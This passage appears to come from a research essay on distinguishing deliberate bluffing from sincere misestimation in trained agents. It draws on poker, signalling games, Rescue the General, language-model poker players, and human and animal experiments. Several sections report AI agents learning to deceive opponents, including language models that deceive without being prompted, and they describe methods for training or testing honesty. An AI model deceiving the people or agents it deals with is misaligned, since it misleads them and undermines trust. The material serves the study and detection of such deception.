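Developers can also hide the action throughout training. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to do this for systems that might gain reward by manipulating people, such as a recommender that makes its users' tastes more predictable. Their method excludes any reward the agent gets by influencing something it should leave alone, in this case the users' tastes. It calculates the reward using the tastes users would have had if the agent had taken some default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

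Sahbane and colleagues applied the method to the war game by removing the signaller's influence on the target's decision during training. The signaller then learned the honest policy of retreating when weak. With the influence left in, it learned to always defend. The game is so simple, they point out, that anyone can find the best policies without training. The result confirms that deception raises the signaller's reward only through its effect on the target's response. It does not show what a particular signaller believed, because one that had overrated itself would also have learned to retreat.

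Sahbane and colleagues' second game has no such direct payoff. The signaller sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and reports a number to the target, which then bets on X. The signaller earns something when the target bets correctly. In one round out of ten, it can earn more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Its most profitable policy is to lie in those rounds and tell the truth in the rest, and the target still does best by following the report. When the researchers removed the signaller's influence on the target, every report earned the same, so the signaller learned nothing.

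A different method, shielding, solved this problem. During training, a program checked each better policy the signaller found and rejected it if it would deceive the target in any possible round. The signaller then learned to report X truthfully every time. Unlike removing the influence, shielding allows the signaller to influence the target honestly.

The hidden-action test would fail in the second game for the same reason as the training. An unseen signaller gains nothing from either a true or a false report, so we can't infer its estimate of X from what it reports. The experimenter could fix this by paying a small amount for each accurate report. A signaller that had been lying to move the target's bet would then report X when unseen, while one that had misread X would repeat its error.

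An agent trained without an incentive to influence its opponent can still change the opponent's beliefs through actions it chose for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such an agent may systematically affect what it has no incentive to control. If the honest signaller returns to the original war game, the target still infers from the retreat that the signaller is weak, and attacks.

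### Seeing an action and drawing an inference from it

An opponent may not see an action, or may see it but infer nothing from it. In the war game, the target holds back in both cases, so a weak signaller retreats in both. In poker, the two cases have different effects.

Suppose the caller tosses a coin after every bet and folds on heads, whatever card it holds. It then calls with probability 0.50, below the switching point of 2/3, so the bettor should bet every Jack, even though the bet deceives no one. The bet is profitable because a player who folds gives up the antes, and this caller folds often enough. A player that stops betting Jacks when folding is impossible must have been relying on folds, but it may not have been trying to change what the caller believed.

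The reverse can happen in the war game. A target might attack anything that retreats, without forming any view of the signaller's strength. A weak signaller that knew this would defend when seen and retreat when unseen, as a deceiver would. The hidden-action test can show that an action depends on the opponent's response, but not that it works by giving the opponent a false belief.

To find out, the experimenter could leave the move visible and tell the target the signaller's type. A target that reasons about strength would then attack a weak signaller whatever the signaller did, so the signaller would retreat and collect its payoff of 1. The target that attacks by reflex would still attack only after a retreat, so the signaller would still defend. In the card game, the experimenter could turn the Jack face up. A sensible caller would then always call, so a bluffer would stop betting, but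 betting would still pay against the caller that tosses a coin.

### Hidden roles in Rescue the General

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a game designed for studying deception, in which trained agents have more room to deceive. In its main scenario, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them, while one red player tries to find and shoot him. One green player earns points by cutting down trees, whatever happens to the general. Only the red player can see which side the others are on, so the rest have to work it out from how players move and shoot.

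Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents on the game's rewards alone. In four other sets, the red player also received a bonus for misleading actions. The bonus for an action is −log ρ, where ρ is the probability that a red player would take it divided by the probability that an observer unsure of the player's role would assign to it. An action half as likely from red as the observer would expect therefore gets a bonus of about 0.69, and one twice as likely gets a penalty of the same size.

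The bonus worked, but its effect was modest. At the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to the other players' true roles when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. A guess based only on the number of players on each side would have given 0.659, so Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But the 95% interval for the 0.617 figure is ±0.08, which includes 0.659. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where losing is −10 and winning is 10.

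Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth less to red than they had expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. Green players, which never received a bonus, started out honest and became increasingly deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that red learned to pass as green, so blue became hostile to green players, and green had to hide its role to survive. This explanation fits the runs with the bonus better, because red did not learn to deceive in the runs without it.

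The researchers identified green's deception by calculating the bonus that its actions would have earned. A high bonus means that green did not act as observers expected, which could happen for several reasons. For example, if green keeps away from trees when blue players are near, it may be hiding its role or just running from players that shoot at it.

For red, the game already contains something close to a hidden-action test. Red can see six tiles and blue only five, so at a distance of six tiles red sees a blue player that cannot see it. These ranges stayed the same during training, so red could have learned them. If red disguises its role to deceive blue, it should drop the disguise at six tiles and resume it at five. Experimenters could compare the two distances without retraining the agents, though other blue players would have to be out of sight.

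Green and blue players have the same range of sight, so each loses sight of the other at the same distance. An experimenter could instead hide the trees from blue players and retrain green under that condition. Blue could still see and shoot green but could no longer recognise it by its tree-cutting. A green player that had avoided trees to hide its role should return to them, while one that had been keeping out of range should stay away. Hiding an action may also require hiding its results, since a player that doesn't see a shooting may still find the body, as Aitchison and colleagues note.

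More recent language models deceive without a special bonus. *The Point of No Return* (2026) collects examples from four open models in five settings where deception is useful but the models are never prompted to deceive. One setting is a bluffing game with hidden information. In another, a model gives directions through a maze, and its advice counts as deceptive if the recommended move is not on a shortest path. By that criterion alone, a model that had misread the maze would also count as deceptive. A hidden-action version would have the model choose a move through the same maze when nobody will receive its advice, and reward it for a short route. If the model still picked the wrong move, its advice to the other player could have been an honest mistake.

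### People with and without an audience

The economists Ewers and Zimmermann ran a version of this test on people in *Image and Misreporting* (2012). They gave 143 participants a 20-question general-knowledge quiz and did not tell them their scores. Each participant then stated whether they had done better or worse than the average of 95 other people, and received 5 euros if they were right. Participants in the private condition only entered their answer on a computer, while those in the audience condition knew they would also have to stand up, give their name and announce their answer to everyone in the room.

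The 5 euros have the same function as the payoff of 1 in the war game. Someone who only wants the money should say "better" if they think the chance that they did better is above 0.5. An audience can lower that threshold. If impressing the room is worth 2 euros to a participant, the threshold falls to 0.3. The audience therefore changes the answers only of people who privately doubt that they did well.

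In private, 48% of participants said they had done better than average, compared with 68% in front of an audience. The overall difference is significant at the 5% level in the regressions but has a p-value of 0.06 in a simpler test, so the evidence for it is moderate. As the threshold argument predicts, the difference came mostly from people with low scores. Among those who answered fewer than 13 questions correctly, 27% claimed to be above average in private and 57% in public. Among those with more than 15 correct answers, the figures were 69% and 72%.

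The 27% gave a wrong answer with money at stake and no audience, so most of them had probably overestimated their scores. The additional 30 percentage points in public are better explained as an attempt to impress. Each person took part in only one condition, so we cannot tell which low scorers in the audience condition were mistaken and which were pretending. Someone who had come to believe an exaggeration because it helps persuade others would repeat it in private and look simply mistaken. The private condition was also not completely private, since the experimenters still received the answers. Ewers and Zimmermann suggest double-blind procedures to further reduce participants' concern about their image.

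In a third condition, participants announced their answers and the experimenter then told the room whether they were right. This resembles turning the Jack face up, because the audience also learns the truth. Overall, 56% claimed to be above average, which was not significantly different from the private figure. Among low scorers, the share fell from 27% in private to 10%, and among high scorers it rose to 93%. Ewers and Zimmermann attribute this to low scorers wanting to seem modest and high scorers wanting to show confidence. Revealing the truth removed the chance to mislead but also gave people new reasons to adjust their answers.

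### Animals that hide food

Studies of how animals behave before an audience use a similar comparison. They can show that an action depends on being watched, but they seldom include a reward that would reveal the animal's own estimate. Ravens, for example, hide food and steal what others have hidden. In an experiment reported in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, 2016), ravens hid food in a room with a window onto a second room. In the observed condition, the window was open and another raven was visible behind it. In the unobserved condition, the window was covered, but the storing raven could still hear the other bird. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* reports that, when observed, ravens hid food faster and returned less often to improve the hiding place.

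This difference could have come from seeing the other bird or its gaze, so Bugnyar added a third condition in which the cover stayed closed but a peephole in it was open. The second room held no bird, only recorded sounds from the unobserved trials, so neither the sight of a competitor nor the sounds alone could explain a difference from the unobserved condition. The ravens had earlier used a peephole to watch a person hide food. Bugnyar concludes that they treated the open peephole as a sign that another bird could see them.

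Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results in animals. *After 150 years of watching* describes the dispute over scrub jays, which move hidden food to a new place if another bird saw them hide it. The researchers who first reported the behaviour argued that jays take the other bird's perspective, while Penn and Povinelli argued that they have learned to move food after being watched. Both explanations predict that a jay will stop moving its food when unobserved. A simple rule about visible watchers is less plausible for the ravens tested with the peephole, because they had to apply their own experience of looking through it to another bird.

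Trained networks can also learn rules that depend on whether an opponent is watching. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues) adapts an experiment on competition for food into a task in which a network chooses among five boxes, two of which contain treats. A stronger opponent takes the best treat it knows about, but a wall sometimes blocks its view while the treats are placed or moved. The networks chose correctly at least 97% of the time in the kinds of situations they had trained on. In unfamiliar ones, they did well when the best choice followed the same pattern as in training and poorly when it did not. A network that responds correctly to a blocked view may therefore have learned what to do in particular situations without working out what the opponent believes. If a trained agent stops bluffing when its action is hidden, the experimenter should repeat the test, blocking the opponent's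 view in a way the agent did not encounter in training.

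## Do the deceptive actions change when the agent faces a different opponent?

Hiding an action removes the opponent's response to it. An experimenter can instead leave the action visible and change how the opponent responds. This test is easier to run in poker because the rules stay the same. A player that bets weak hands to make opponents fold should bet fewer of them against an opponent that folds less often.

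### Running the test

In the three-card game, the experimenter replaces the caller with a script that calls at a set rate, whatever card it holds. The agent plays enough hands to learn how often the script calls, or reads the rate in its prompt. The experimenter then deals the agent a series of Jacks and records how many it bets. In a larger game, the experimenter would also have to keep the earlier betting and any shared cards the same each time. The experimenter repeats this at other calling rates, in random order, then returns to the first rate. If the agent's betting has drifted over time, it won't return to its earlier level.

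The script also lets us check whether the agent has noticed the change. Against a caller that ignores its own card, a Queen wins half of its showdowns, so if the calling rate is c, betting a Queen earns 1 − c on average, while checking it earns 0. An accurate player, which used to check its Queens, should start betting them. If an agent still checks every Queen when the script often folds, it may not have noticed the new opponent, and we can learn little from how it plays the Jack.

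An agent that learns the rate from play will not learn it exactly. Suppose the true rate is 0.60, which is below the accurate player's switching point of 2/3. After 50 bets, the observed share of calls has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it will be above 2/3 about one time in six. An accurate player that relied on this record would then check its Jacks. After 500 bets, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

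Testing a series of calling rates is better than testing one opponent that always calls. The single test can't distinguish an accurate player from one that gives the Jack a 25% chance of winning, because both stop betting the Jack against that opponent. With several rates, the experimenter can see where the betting stops and how sharply. Betting equally often at every rate suggests a habit or an agent that hasn't noticed the change. We would expect an accurate player's betting to drop sharply near a calling rate of 2/3, and a drop elsewhere suggests an error about the cards or the opponent. A gradual decline could come from an agent that is unsure of the rate or that chooses partly at random.

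An extreme opponent is also easy to recognise. Poker players use the term "calling station" for someone who calls almost every bet, and they commonly advise never bluffing one. A language model could follow this advice without estimating anything. The advice is less useful at a calling rate of 0.60, where an accurate player bets its Jacks if the bet is 1 but checks them if the bet is 2.

### A poker program with readable code

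The conclusion of this test is hard to check for a neural network, because nobody can easily read the cause of a bet from the network's weights. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, produced poker programs that allow such a check. Their method builds a set of strategies by repeatedly finding an equilibrium mixture of the strategies so far and adding a new one that does well against that mixture. Usually a neural network learns the new strategy, but here a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote it as a Python program. In the strongest variant, an evolutionary search kept modifying the programs and favoured those with the highest scores.

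Hennes and colleagues tested the programs in 100-hand matches of Leduc Hold'em, played with a deck of two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. The opponents were one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and one that plays a computed equilibrium. They report that the program with the best average score stops bluffing against the opponent that always calls and bluffs relentlessly against the one that folds. They describe this change but do not count the bluffs.

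The published code explains the change. The program counts how often the opponent has folded, called or raised in each situation, and uses the counts to estimate the probability f that a raise will produce a fold. It also estimates e, its chance of winning a showdown. If the pot is P, a raise costs r and there is no bet to match, it values its options as follows and picks the higher:

- Check: eP
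- Raise: fP + (1 − f)(e(P + 2r) − r)

When f is 0, raising is better only if e is above one half, so the program stops raising weak hands. When f is 1, a raise is worth the whole pot whatever the program holds. The program raises a hand that cannot win at showdown if f is above r/(P + r), which is one half for a pot-sized raise. An experimenter who concluded from the play alone that the bluffs depended on expected folds would have been right.

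The comment at the top of the program gives a different explanation, a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent's passivity and aggression, but the code contains no such parameter. The language model may have written the comment for an earlier version. A researcher who relied on the comment would have named the wrong cause.

The code also contains mistaken estimates that a change in bluffing would not reveal. The program uses the same estimate e whether or not the opponent calls, so it overrates its hand when a selective opponent calls. Neither simple opponent would expose this error, because one calls with everything and the other never calls a raise.

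A different error does affect play against the opponent that always calls. After a call in the first betting round, the program treats the opponent as more likely to hold a Jack and less likely to hold a King, although this opponent's calls reveal nothing about its card. It also ignores that two cards of the same rank may remain in the deck. Suppose the program holds a King and the shared card is a Jack. The four remaining cards are two Queens, which lose to the King; one King, which ties; and one Jack, which gives the opponent a winning pair. Counting a tie as half a win, the program's true chance is 62.5%, but it calculates about 46%. As a result, once it has learned that this opponent doesn't fold, it checks a hand it should raise. The program therefore bluffs strategically and also misestimates the strength of its hand.

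The winnings in the study are a poor measure of how often a strategy bluffs. Averaged over three runs, the strategies from the evolutionary search won 110.3 per match against the opponent that always calls, compared with 62.1 for the fixed equilibrium strategy. Against the opponent that folds, they won 42.0, less than the fixed strategy's 57.4. The single program that Hennes and colleagues describe did better, as its published scores imply that it won about 242 in total from the two simple opponents, twice as much as the fixed strategy.

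### Agents that learn from earlier hands

A neural network can adapt in a similar way if it receives a record of past play. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a network that takes in its cards, the betting in the current hand and every completed hand against the same opponent. Its weights stay fixed during a match, so it can learn about an opponent only through this record. In training it faced earlier versions of itself and simple scripted opponents, including a calling station and one that nearly always folds.

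Murgoci and colleagues tested the same trained network with the record of earlier hands visible and with it blanked out, to isolate the record's effect. They trained the network eight times from different random starting points and measured winnings in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. In Leduc, it won 1.10 per hand with the record and 0.54 without it against the opponents from training. Against unfamiliar scripted opponents, it won 1.16 with the record and 0.52 without it. In Kuhn's three-card poker, it won 0.38 with the record and 0.09 without it against familiar opponents, and 0.10 and 0.03 against unfamiliar ones.

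The network therefore used what it had seen of its opponents. But Murgoci and colleagues measured winnings rather than bluffs, and the largest gains in Leduc came against opponents that raise too often. An agent can profit from such opponents by calling more, without changing how it bluffs.

The design would allow a precise opponent-change test because the record of earlier hands is an input to the network. An experimenter could give the network a Jack in the same position twice, once after 99 hands against the calling station and once after 99 hands against the opponent that folds. Any difference in its probability of betting would have to come from the record, since the weights, the card and the current betting would be identical.

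Language models can keep such a record in words. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play Texas Hold'em against one another for 100 hands per session. Some agents could write notes between hands and read them later, and some received advice on poker strategy. Lin and Hou ran five sessions for each of the four combinations of notes and advice.

Lin and Hou examined 43 cases in which an agent first wrote down a description of an opponent, such as "aggressive player", and compared its play before and after the note. Their measure combined how often the agent raised, how much it bet and how often it folded to a raise. The average shift was 0.51, compared with 0.27 for agents without memory, whose play they split at arbitrary points. The difference is large (Cohen's d = 1.20) but not statistically significant (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.26). They attribute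 the lack of significance to the high variance of poker.

The timing of the notes could also explain some of the difference. Agents usually wrote their first description within seven hands, so the "before" figure was often based on very little play and could differ a lot from the later average by chance. The agents without memory would therefore show a smaller shift even if the notes had no effect, unless their arbitrary split points came equally early.

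The study's counts of deception raise a similar problem. Simple bluffs occurred in 14% to 25% of hands across all four conditions. Bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold occurred in 18.2% of hands when agents had both memory and advice, in 11.6% when they had only memory, and never when they had no memory. But agents without memory were told not to create any files, so they left no notes in which a researcher could find such a prediction, even if they made one.

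In one example, an agent wrote that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the fourth shared card. It later raised in three consecutive rounds with a nine and a six, and Doyle folded. Given the note, the agent was plausibly bluffing, but the note doesn't show that it had judged Doyle correctly. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions of opponents against how those opponents actually played. Only 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, not significantly better than chance. Stronger descriptions did tend to go with more unusual opponents (correlation 0.36).

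An experimenter could edit the file to test whether the agent's raises depended on its note. If the experimenter changed the note to "Doyle never folds" and the agent then stopped raising with the nine and the six, its earlier raises would have depended on expecting Doyle to fold. The edit would change the agent's belief about Doyle but not how Doyle plays, so the test would also work with an agent whose notes are wrong.

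### Why an unchanged bluff may mean nothing

An agent that keeps bluffing an opponent who always calls may have no way of adapting to that opponent. Murgoci and colleagues write that poker programs that approximate an equilibrium treat every hand as independent, using only the cards and betting in that hand. They list Pluribus, which reached superhuman strength in multiplayer poker, among the strongest of these programs. Pluribus would therefore bluff as often as before even if an opponent had called every bet for a thousand hands.

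Pluribus is in effect a frozen agent, so its bluffs look like a fixed habit in the test. But it learned them in training, where opponents sometimes folded. To show that the bluffs depended on those folds, an experimenter would have to retrain it against opponents that never fold.

The program's winnings would not reveal the problem either. In the three-card game, a bettor that follows the equilibrium, betting one Jack in three, normally wins 1/18 per hand. Against a caller that calls with every card, all of its bluffs lose, but its winnings rise to 2/9 per hand, four times as much, because the caller also calls every bet it makes with a King. It would win 1/3 per hand if it stopped bluffing.

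Murgoci and colleagues give comparable figures for Kuhn's full game, using an equilibrium strategy that doesn't adapt to its opponent. It wins 0.096 chips per hand from the calling station, while the best possible strategy against that opponent wins 0.375. Against an opponent that always folds, it wins 0.144 chips per hand, while betting every time would win 1.

A positive result is therefore more informative than a null one. If an agent bluffs less often as its opponent calls more often, its play must depend on something about the opponent.

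### Rewarding the agent for seeming weak

Changing how often the opponent calls makes a bluff more or less profitable. The experimenter can also change the incentives so that the agent gains by seeming weak instead of strong. A bluffer should then understate its strength, while an agent that sincerely overestimates its strength has no reason to change its estimate. DeepNash has made a weak Stratego piece look strong and a strong one look weak, but in different positions and with its rewards unchanged.

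The comparison can also separate a bluff from a mistaken estimate when both are present. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of beating a rival at p, but states p + m to deter the rival from competing and p − m to lure the rival in. Half the difference between the statements is m, the strategic part. The midpoint is p, which the experimenter can compare with the agent's true chance. This assumes the two shifts are equally large, which fails near the ends of the scale. An agent that puts its chance at 95% can exaggerate by only 5 points but can understate by far more.

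Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, ran this test with 464 people in Amsterdam. The figures below come from that working paper, and the version published in 2018 reports the same directions of change. Participants had eight minutes to solve up to 15 puzzles from a reasoning test. Each stated the probability that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. The experimenters paid for accuracy, using a rule under which an honest statement earns the most on average if nothing else depends on it.

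They also paired each sender with a receiver from the same group. If the two competed, the one with the higher score won. In the baseline condition, the pair had to compete for 10 euros, and nobody saw anyone else's statement. In the two strategic conditions, the receiver saw the sender's statement and could take a smaller sure payment instead of competing. The sender received 10 euros if the receiver stayed out. If the receiver competed, the sender could win nothing when the aim was to deter, and received 15 or 25 euros when the aim was to lure.

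The table gives the average stated probability, in percent. Senders never saw the receivers' statements.

| Condition | Male senders | Male receivers | Female senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| Sender gains by deterring | 73 | 76 | No significant change |
| Sender gains by luring | 53 | 65 | 51 |

Male senders raised their statements when they wanted to deter (p = 0.019) and lowered them when they wanted to lure (p = 0.045). For women, only the reduction appeared, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.075). A further condition tested the effect of being observed alone. The receiver saw the statement but had to compete anyway, and male senders' statements rose by only 3 points, which was not significant. Ewers and Zimmermann had found a larger audience effect, but their participants had to stand up and give their names, whereas the senders here remained anonymous.

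The men's two strategic figures average 63, close to their baseline of 65, and the strategic shift is about 10 points in each direction. Half of all participants are in the top two of their group, and men scored almost the same as women on the test, so accurate probabilities from the men would average about 50. The men therefore seem to have overestimated themselves by about 13 to 15 points and also to have misrepresented their estimates when doing so was to their advantage. Charness and colleagues more cautiously call the high baseline consistent with overconfidence but not conclusive evidence of it.

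Misleading the receiver cost senders little, since a statement 10 points away from their true estimate loses them only 10 cents on average under the payment rule. It could also succeed. When the sender's aim was to deter entry and the sure payment was 5.50 euros, 23 of 25 receivers entered if their own stated confidence was at least as high as the sender's, but only 4 of 23 did if it was lower. In earlier sessions, the sure payment was 3.50 euros and 28 of 30 receivers entered, so those senders had little chance of deterring anyone.

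Male receivers' statements also rose in the deterring condition, to 76, although no rival would see them, so they could not have been trying to deter anyone. Charness and colleagues suggest that men are used to competitive situations where seeming confident helps, and that they respond the same way, perhaps unconsciously, when it doesn't. If so, the senders' rise to 73 may also have been partly habit. The luring condition gives clearer evidence of bluffing, because senders lowered their statements to 53 while receivers stayed at 65.

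Alternatively, the receivers may have sincerely become more confident. In a later experiment, Schulz and colleagues (2024) compared two settings, only one of which let players gain by exaggerating their ability in order to deter competitors, and measured the players' confidence afterwards. Overconfidence persisted when players could gain from exaggerating and disappeared when they could not. The motive to mislead may therefore change players' estimates as well as their statements. A player whose estimate rose when they wanted to deter competitors and fell when they wanted to lure them would look like a bluffer in the reversal test, despite believing everything they said.

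## Do the deceptive actions persist when there is no opponent to deceive?

It is hard to tell whether an agent is bluffing or mistaken when its estimates shift with its motives and it has a rival to deter or lure. The single-player test removes the rival, and with it the motive to deceive, but keeps the hidden facts and the payoffs. If the agent still acts as if its weak hand were strong, it cannot be trying to mislead anyone.

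In the card game, the plain version of this test detects only habits and large errors. More sensitive versions could each test a different explanation.

### Ways to remove the opponent

One version of the game without an opponent keeps only the showdown and lets the agent bet on the result, as the ticket on the Jack does. At odds of 3 to 1, the agent wins 3 if the Jack is higher and loses its stake of 1 otherwise. The player that gives its Jack a 0.25 chance of being higher expects 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, so it is indifferent. At 3.5 to 1, it expects to gain 0.125 and accepts, while the player that only underestimates how often its opponent calls refuses at any odds.

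Raising the odds in small steps also measures how much the agent overrates its Jack. An agent that first accepts at k to 1 puts the Jack's chance of winning at about 1/(k + 1), provided that it tries only to maximize its average winnings. A risk-seeking agent would accept at lower odds. The wager leaves out the game's betting, calling and folding, so it tests only whether the agent overrates its cards.

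Another construction keeps the betting but replaces the caller with a random device that responds at the same rates, and the experimenter announces those rates. For example, the device could draw a Queen or a King, then call with every King and 40% of its Queens, for an overall rate of 0.70. The stakes, the chance of a fold and the link between calls and strong cards stay the same, but there is no opponent to form a false belief, and the agent no longer has to estimate the calling rate. If the player that underestimated calls accepts the announced rate, it now checks its Jack, because a bet loses 1.1 on average and a check loses 1. The player that overrates its Jack still bets, because it expects to lose 0.4 by betting and 0.5 by checking. This construction therefore tests whether the agent's mistake was about the opponent.

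Betting a weak hand against the device can be correct, because the device can fold. Continued betting is evidence of a mistake only if the device calls often enough that betting loses more than checking.

The experimenter can also retrain the agent from scratch, with the same algorithm, network and cards, in a game where no opponent ever acts and every hand goes to a showdown. This tests whether the training method produces the error without an opponent, which it does if the retrained agent also bets its Jacks. Retraining cannot show what the original agent believed.

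### The winner's curse without a seller

Economists have run experiments much like these on people to study the winner's curse, in which bidders pay more for an item than it turns out to be worth. In one standard task, a buyer bids for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows this value, but the company is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner sells if the bid is at least as high as the company's value to the owner.

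A buyer whose bid of 60 is accepted loses 15 on average, even though the deal looks like a good opportunity. The owner accepts that bid only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. Its average value to the owner is then 30, which makes it worth 45 to the buyer. The buyer loses a quarter of any accepted bid on average, so the best bid is 0. People typically bid between 50 and 75.

Buyers might bid too much because they misjudge the owner, and two theories attribute such errors to false beliefs about other people. In Eyster and Rabin's theory of "cursed equilibrium", people correctly predict how often others will accept but underestimate how much that depends on what the others know. In the "level-k" theory that Crawford and Iriberri applied to auctions, people assume that others reason less deeply than they do themselves.

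Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this idea by removing the owner. Participants saw 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, which the computer then turned face down and shuffled. They entered a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise nothing happened. The calculation is the same as for the company, but the instructions did not mention a seller. Across various versions of the task, 388 people each played 60 rounds.

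The participants still bid too much. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks, and between 8% and 40% of bids were the optimal 0. Because people might avoid bidding 0 out of boredom, Charness and Levin also used cards worth 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and earns a profit on average. Between 83% and 88% of bids on these cards were too high.

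Misjudging another person cannot explain these bids, since there was no other person. But participants may have treated the deck as if it were a seller and made the cursed-equilibrium error about it. The average bid was close to the 37.5 that the theory predicts for a fully "cursed" buyer.

Charness and Levin checked this with a simpler deck, with half the cards worth 0 and half worth 99. Someone who ignored the link between winning and value would expect every card to bring in 74.25, the average after the 50% increase. They would bid 0, because that wins half the time and a bid of 99 costs more than 74.25. An accurate bidder would also bid 0, because a bid of 99 is equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99. Yet between 41% and 70% of bids were above 0.

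Some participants might have bid high because they enjoyed the gamble, so Charness and Levin offered 86 other people the same kinds of choices, written out as lotteries with their probabilities and payoffs. About 80% chose the lottery that corresponded to the best bid, so most of the high bidders in the card task were probably not seeking risk. Charness and Levin conclude that people have difficulty with contingent reasoning, which here means asking what a card must be worth if the bid succeeds. The poker program that Hennes and colleagues published makes the same mistake by valuing its hand equally whether or not the opponent calls.

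### Bidding against one's own earlier bids

Charness and Levin had no comparison group with a human seller, so their results don't show whether misjudging people adds to the error. In *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) had the same participants bid against other people and then against a computer whose strategy they knew.

In their auction, two bidders each see their own number from 0 to 10, and the item is worth the higher of the two numbers. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. Each player should bid their own number. Bidding less never lowers the price, because the winner pays the other player's bid, and it can lose an item worth more than its price. Bidding more changes the result only if the other player's bid lies between the player's own number and the player's bid. The player then wins the item, but it is worth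 no more than its price unless the other player bid below their own number.

Overbidding can still make sense to someone who believes that the other player's bid is unrelated to that player's number. For example, a bidder with this belief who holds a 3 would expect the item to be worth about 5.5 and bid that much.

Participants played 11 auctions against other people, one with each possible number, without learning the results. They then played 11 more against a computer that used their own earlier bids. This is close to the announced random device, because participants knew how the opponent would bid but not which number it had. Participants who had overbid now faced an overbidder, so they should have lowered their bids.

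In the main condition, 25 of the 62 participants overbid in most of the first 11 auctions. Of these, 14 also overbid in most of the second 11, and only 6 switched to mostly bidding their number or less. The 14 gave up an average of about $2.80 each by not responding in the best way to their own earlier bids. Forgetting those bids probably doesn't explain this, since 10 of 18 overbidders also kept overbidding in a condition that displayed them. In another condition, nobody could bid below their own number, so overbidding could never help, whatever a player believed about the others. Overbids there were almost the same size on average as in the other conditions.

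If false beliefs about rivals had caused the overbidding, it should have decreased once participants knew the rival's strategy. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that their results cast serious doubt on explanations based on beliefs. They leave open the possibility that participants used a fixed rule, such as bidding the item's average value given their own number. Participants may also have failed to connect bids with numbers in every condition, or failed to consider what winning implied about the item's value.

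Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) argue in their reply, *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, that this conclusion misuses the theory and that belief-based models are compatible with some of the observations. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) report in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* that the reply used a broader definition of overbidders. Under that definition, overbidders clearly overbid against the computer at only 4 of the 11 numbers.

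Camerer and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 46 students and again found little change in the median bid between the two parts. They explain this with quantal response, a model in which people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing bid b is proportional to exp(λU(b)), where U(b) is its expected payoff and λ is the person's sensitivity to payoffs. When λ is 0, choices are random. If the opponent in this auction bids their own number, every bid at or above one's own number earns the same on average, so a person who overbids has no incentive to stop.

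For each participant, Camerer and colleagues estimated λ from the auctions against people and used it to predict the bids against the computer. For 36 of the 46 participants, these predictions were far more accurate than those of a model in which people respond almost perfectly to their own earlier bids. The same was true of most participants in the original experiment.

The argument that overbidding loses nothing works best for people who had bid close to their own numbers. Those who had overbid faced an overbidding computer and lost money by continuing, so the model has to treat many of them as insensitive to payoffs. An agent that barely responds to its winnings may therefore repeat a bad action in a single-player test even if its estimate is not distorted. The experimenter should increase the loss from the suspect action before concluding that an agent repeats it because of a mistaken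 estimate.

Later work has not settled on one cause. Koch and Penczynski conclude that models of these auctions need to allow for both false beliefs about others and failures to consider what winning implies. Moser attributes a substantial part of the winner's curse to errors in hypothetical thinking. The card experiment shows that people can overbid without misjudging an opponent, but misjudging may still contribute when there is an opponent.

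### Overestimates that training produces by itself

The learning method can inflate a trained agent's estimates even when there is no opponent. After each action, Q-learning, the method behind DQN, moves its estimate of that action's return towards the reward received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. Estimates contain random errors, so the highest of several is likely to be too high.

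Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two is +1 three times in four and −1 one time in four, so it averages 0.5. With four such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.875.

This bias can produce a bet that looks like a bluff. Suppose an agent with a weak hand loses 1 if it checks, which ends the hand. If it bets, it then chooses between two actions that each lose 1.3 on average. With the same random errors as before, the higher of its two estimates averages −0.8, so it learns that betting is worth about −0.8, prefers it to checking, and loses an extra 0.3 per hand. This could happen even if a shuffled deck determined every result, but not in the three-card game, where the bettor acts only once and has no later choice to overestimate.

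*Double Q-learning* (Hado van Hasselt, 2010) analyses the bias using roulette. The agent could leave the table or make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with one common setting still valued the bets at more than 20 dollars. Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors, using one to choose the best next action and the other to value it. In the weak-hand example, the estimated value of betting would then average −1.3, and the agent would learn to check.

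To find the cause of a suspicious bet, an experimenter can train one agent with ordinary Q-learning and another with double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation bias. Both agents train in the game without an opponent. If only the agent with ordinary Q-learning bets its weak hands, its bets probably come from this bias.

### A misjudged position with nothing hidden

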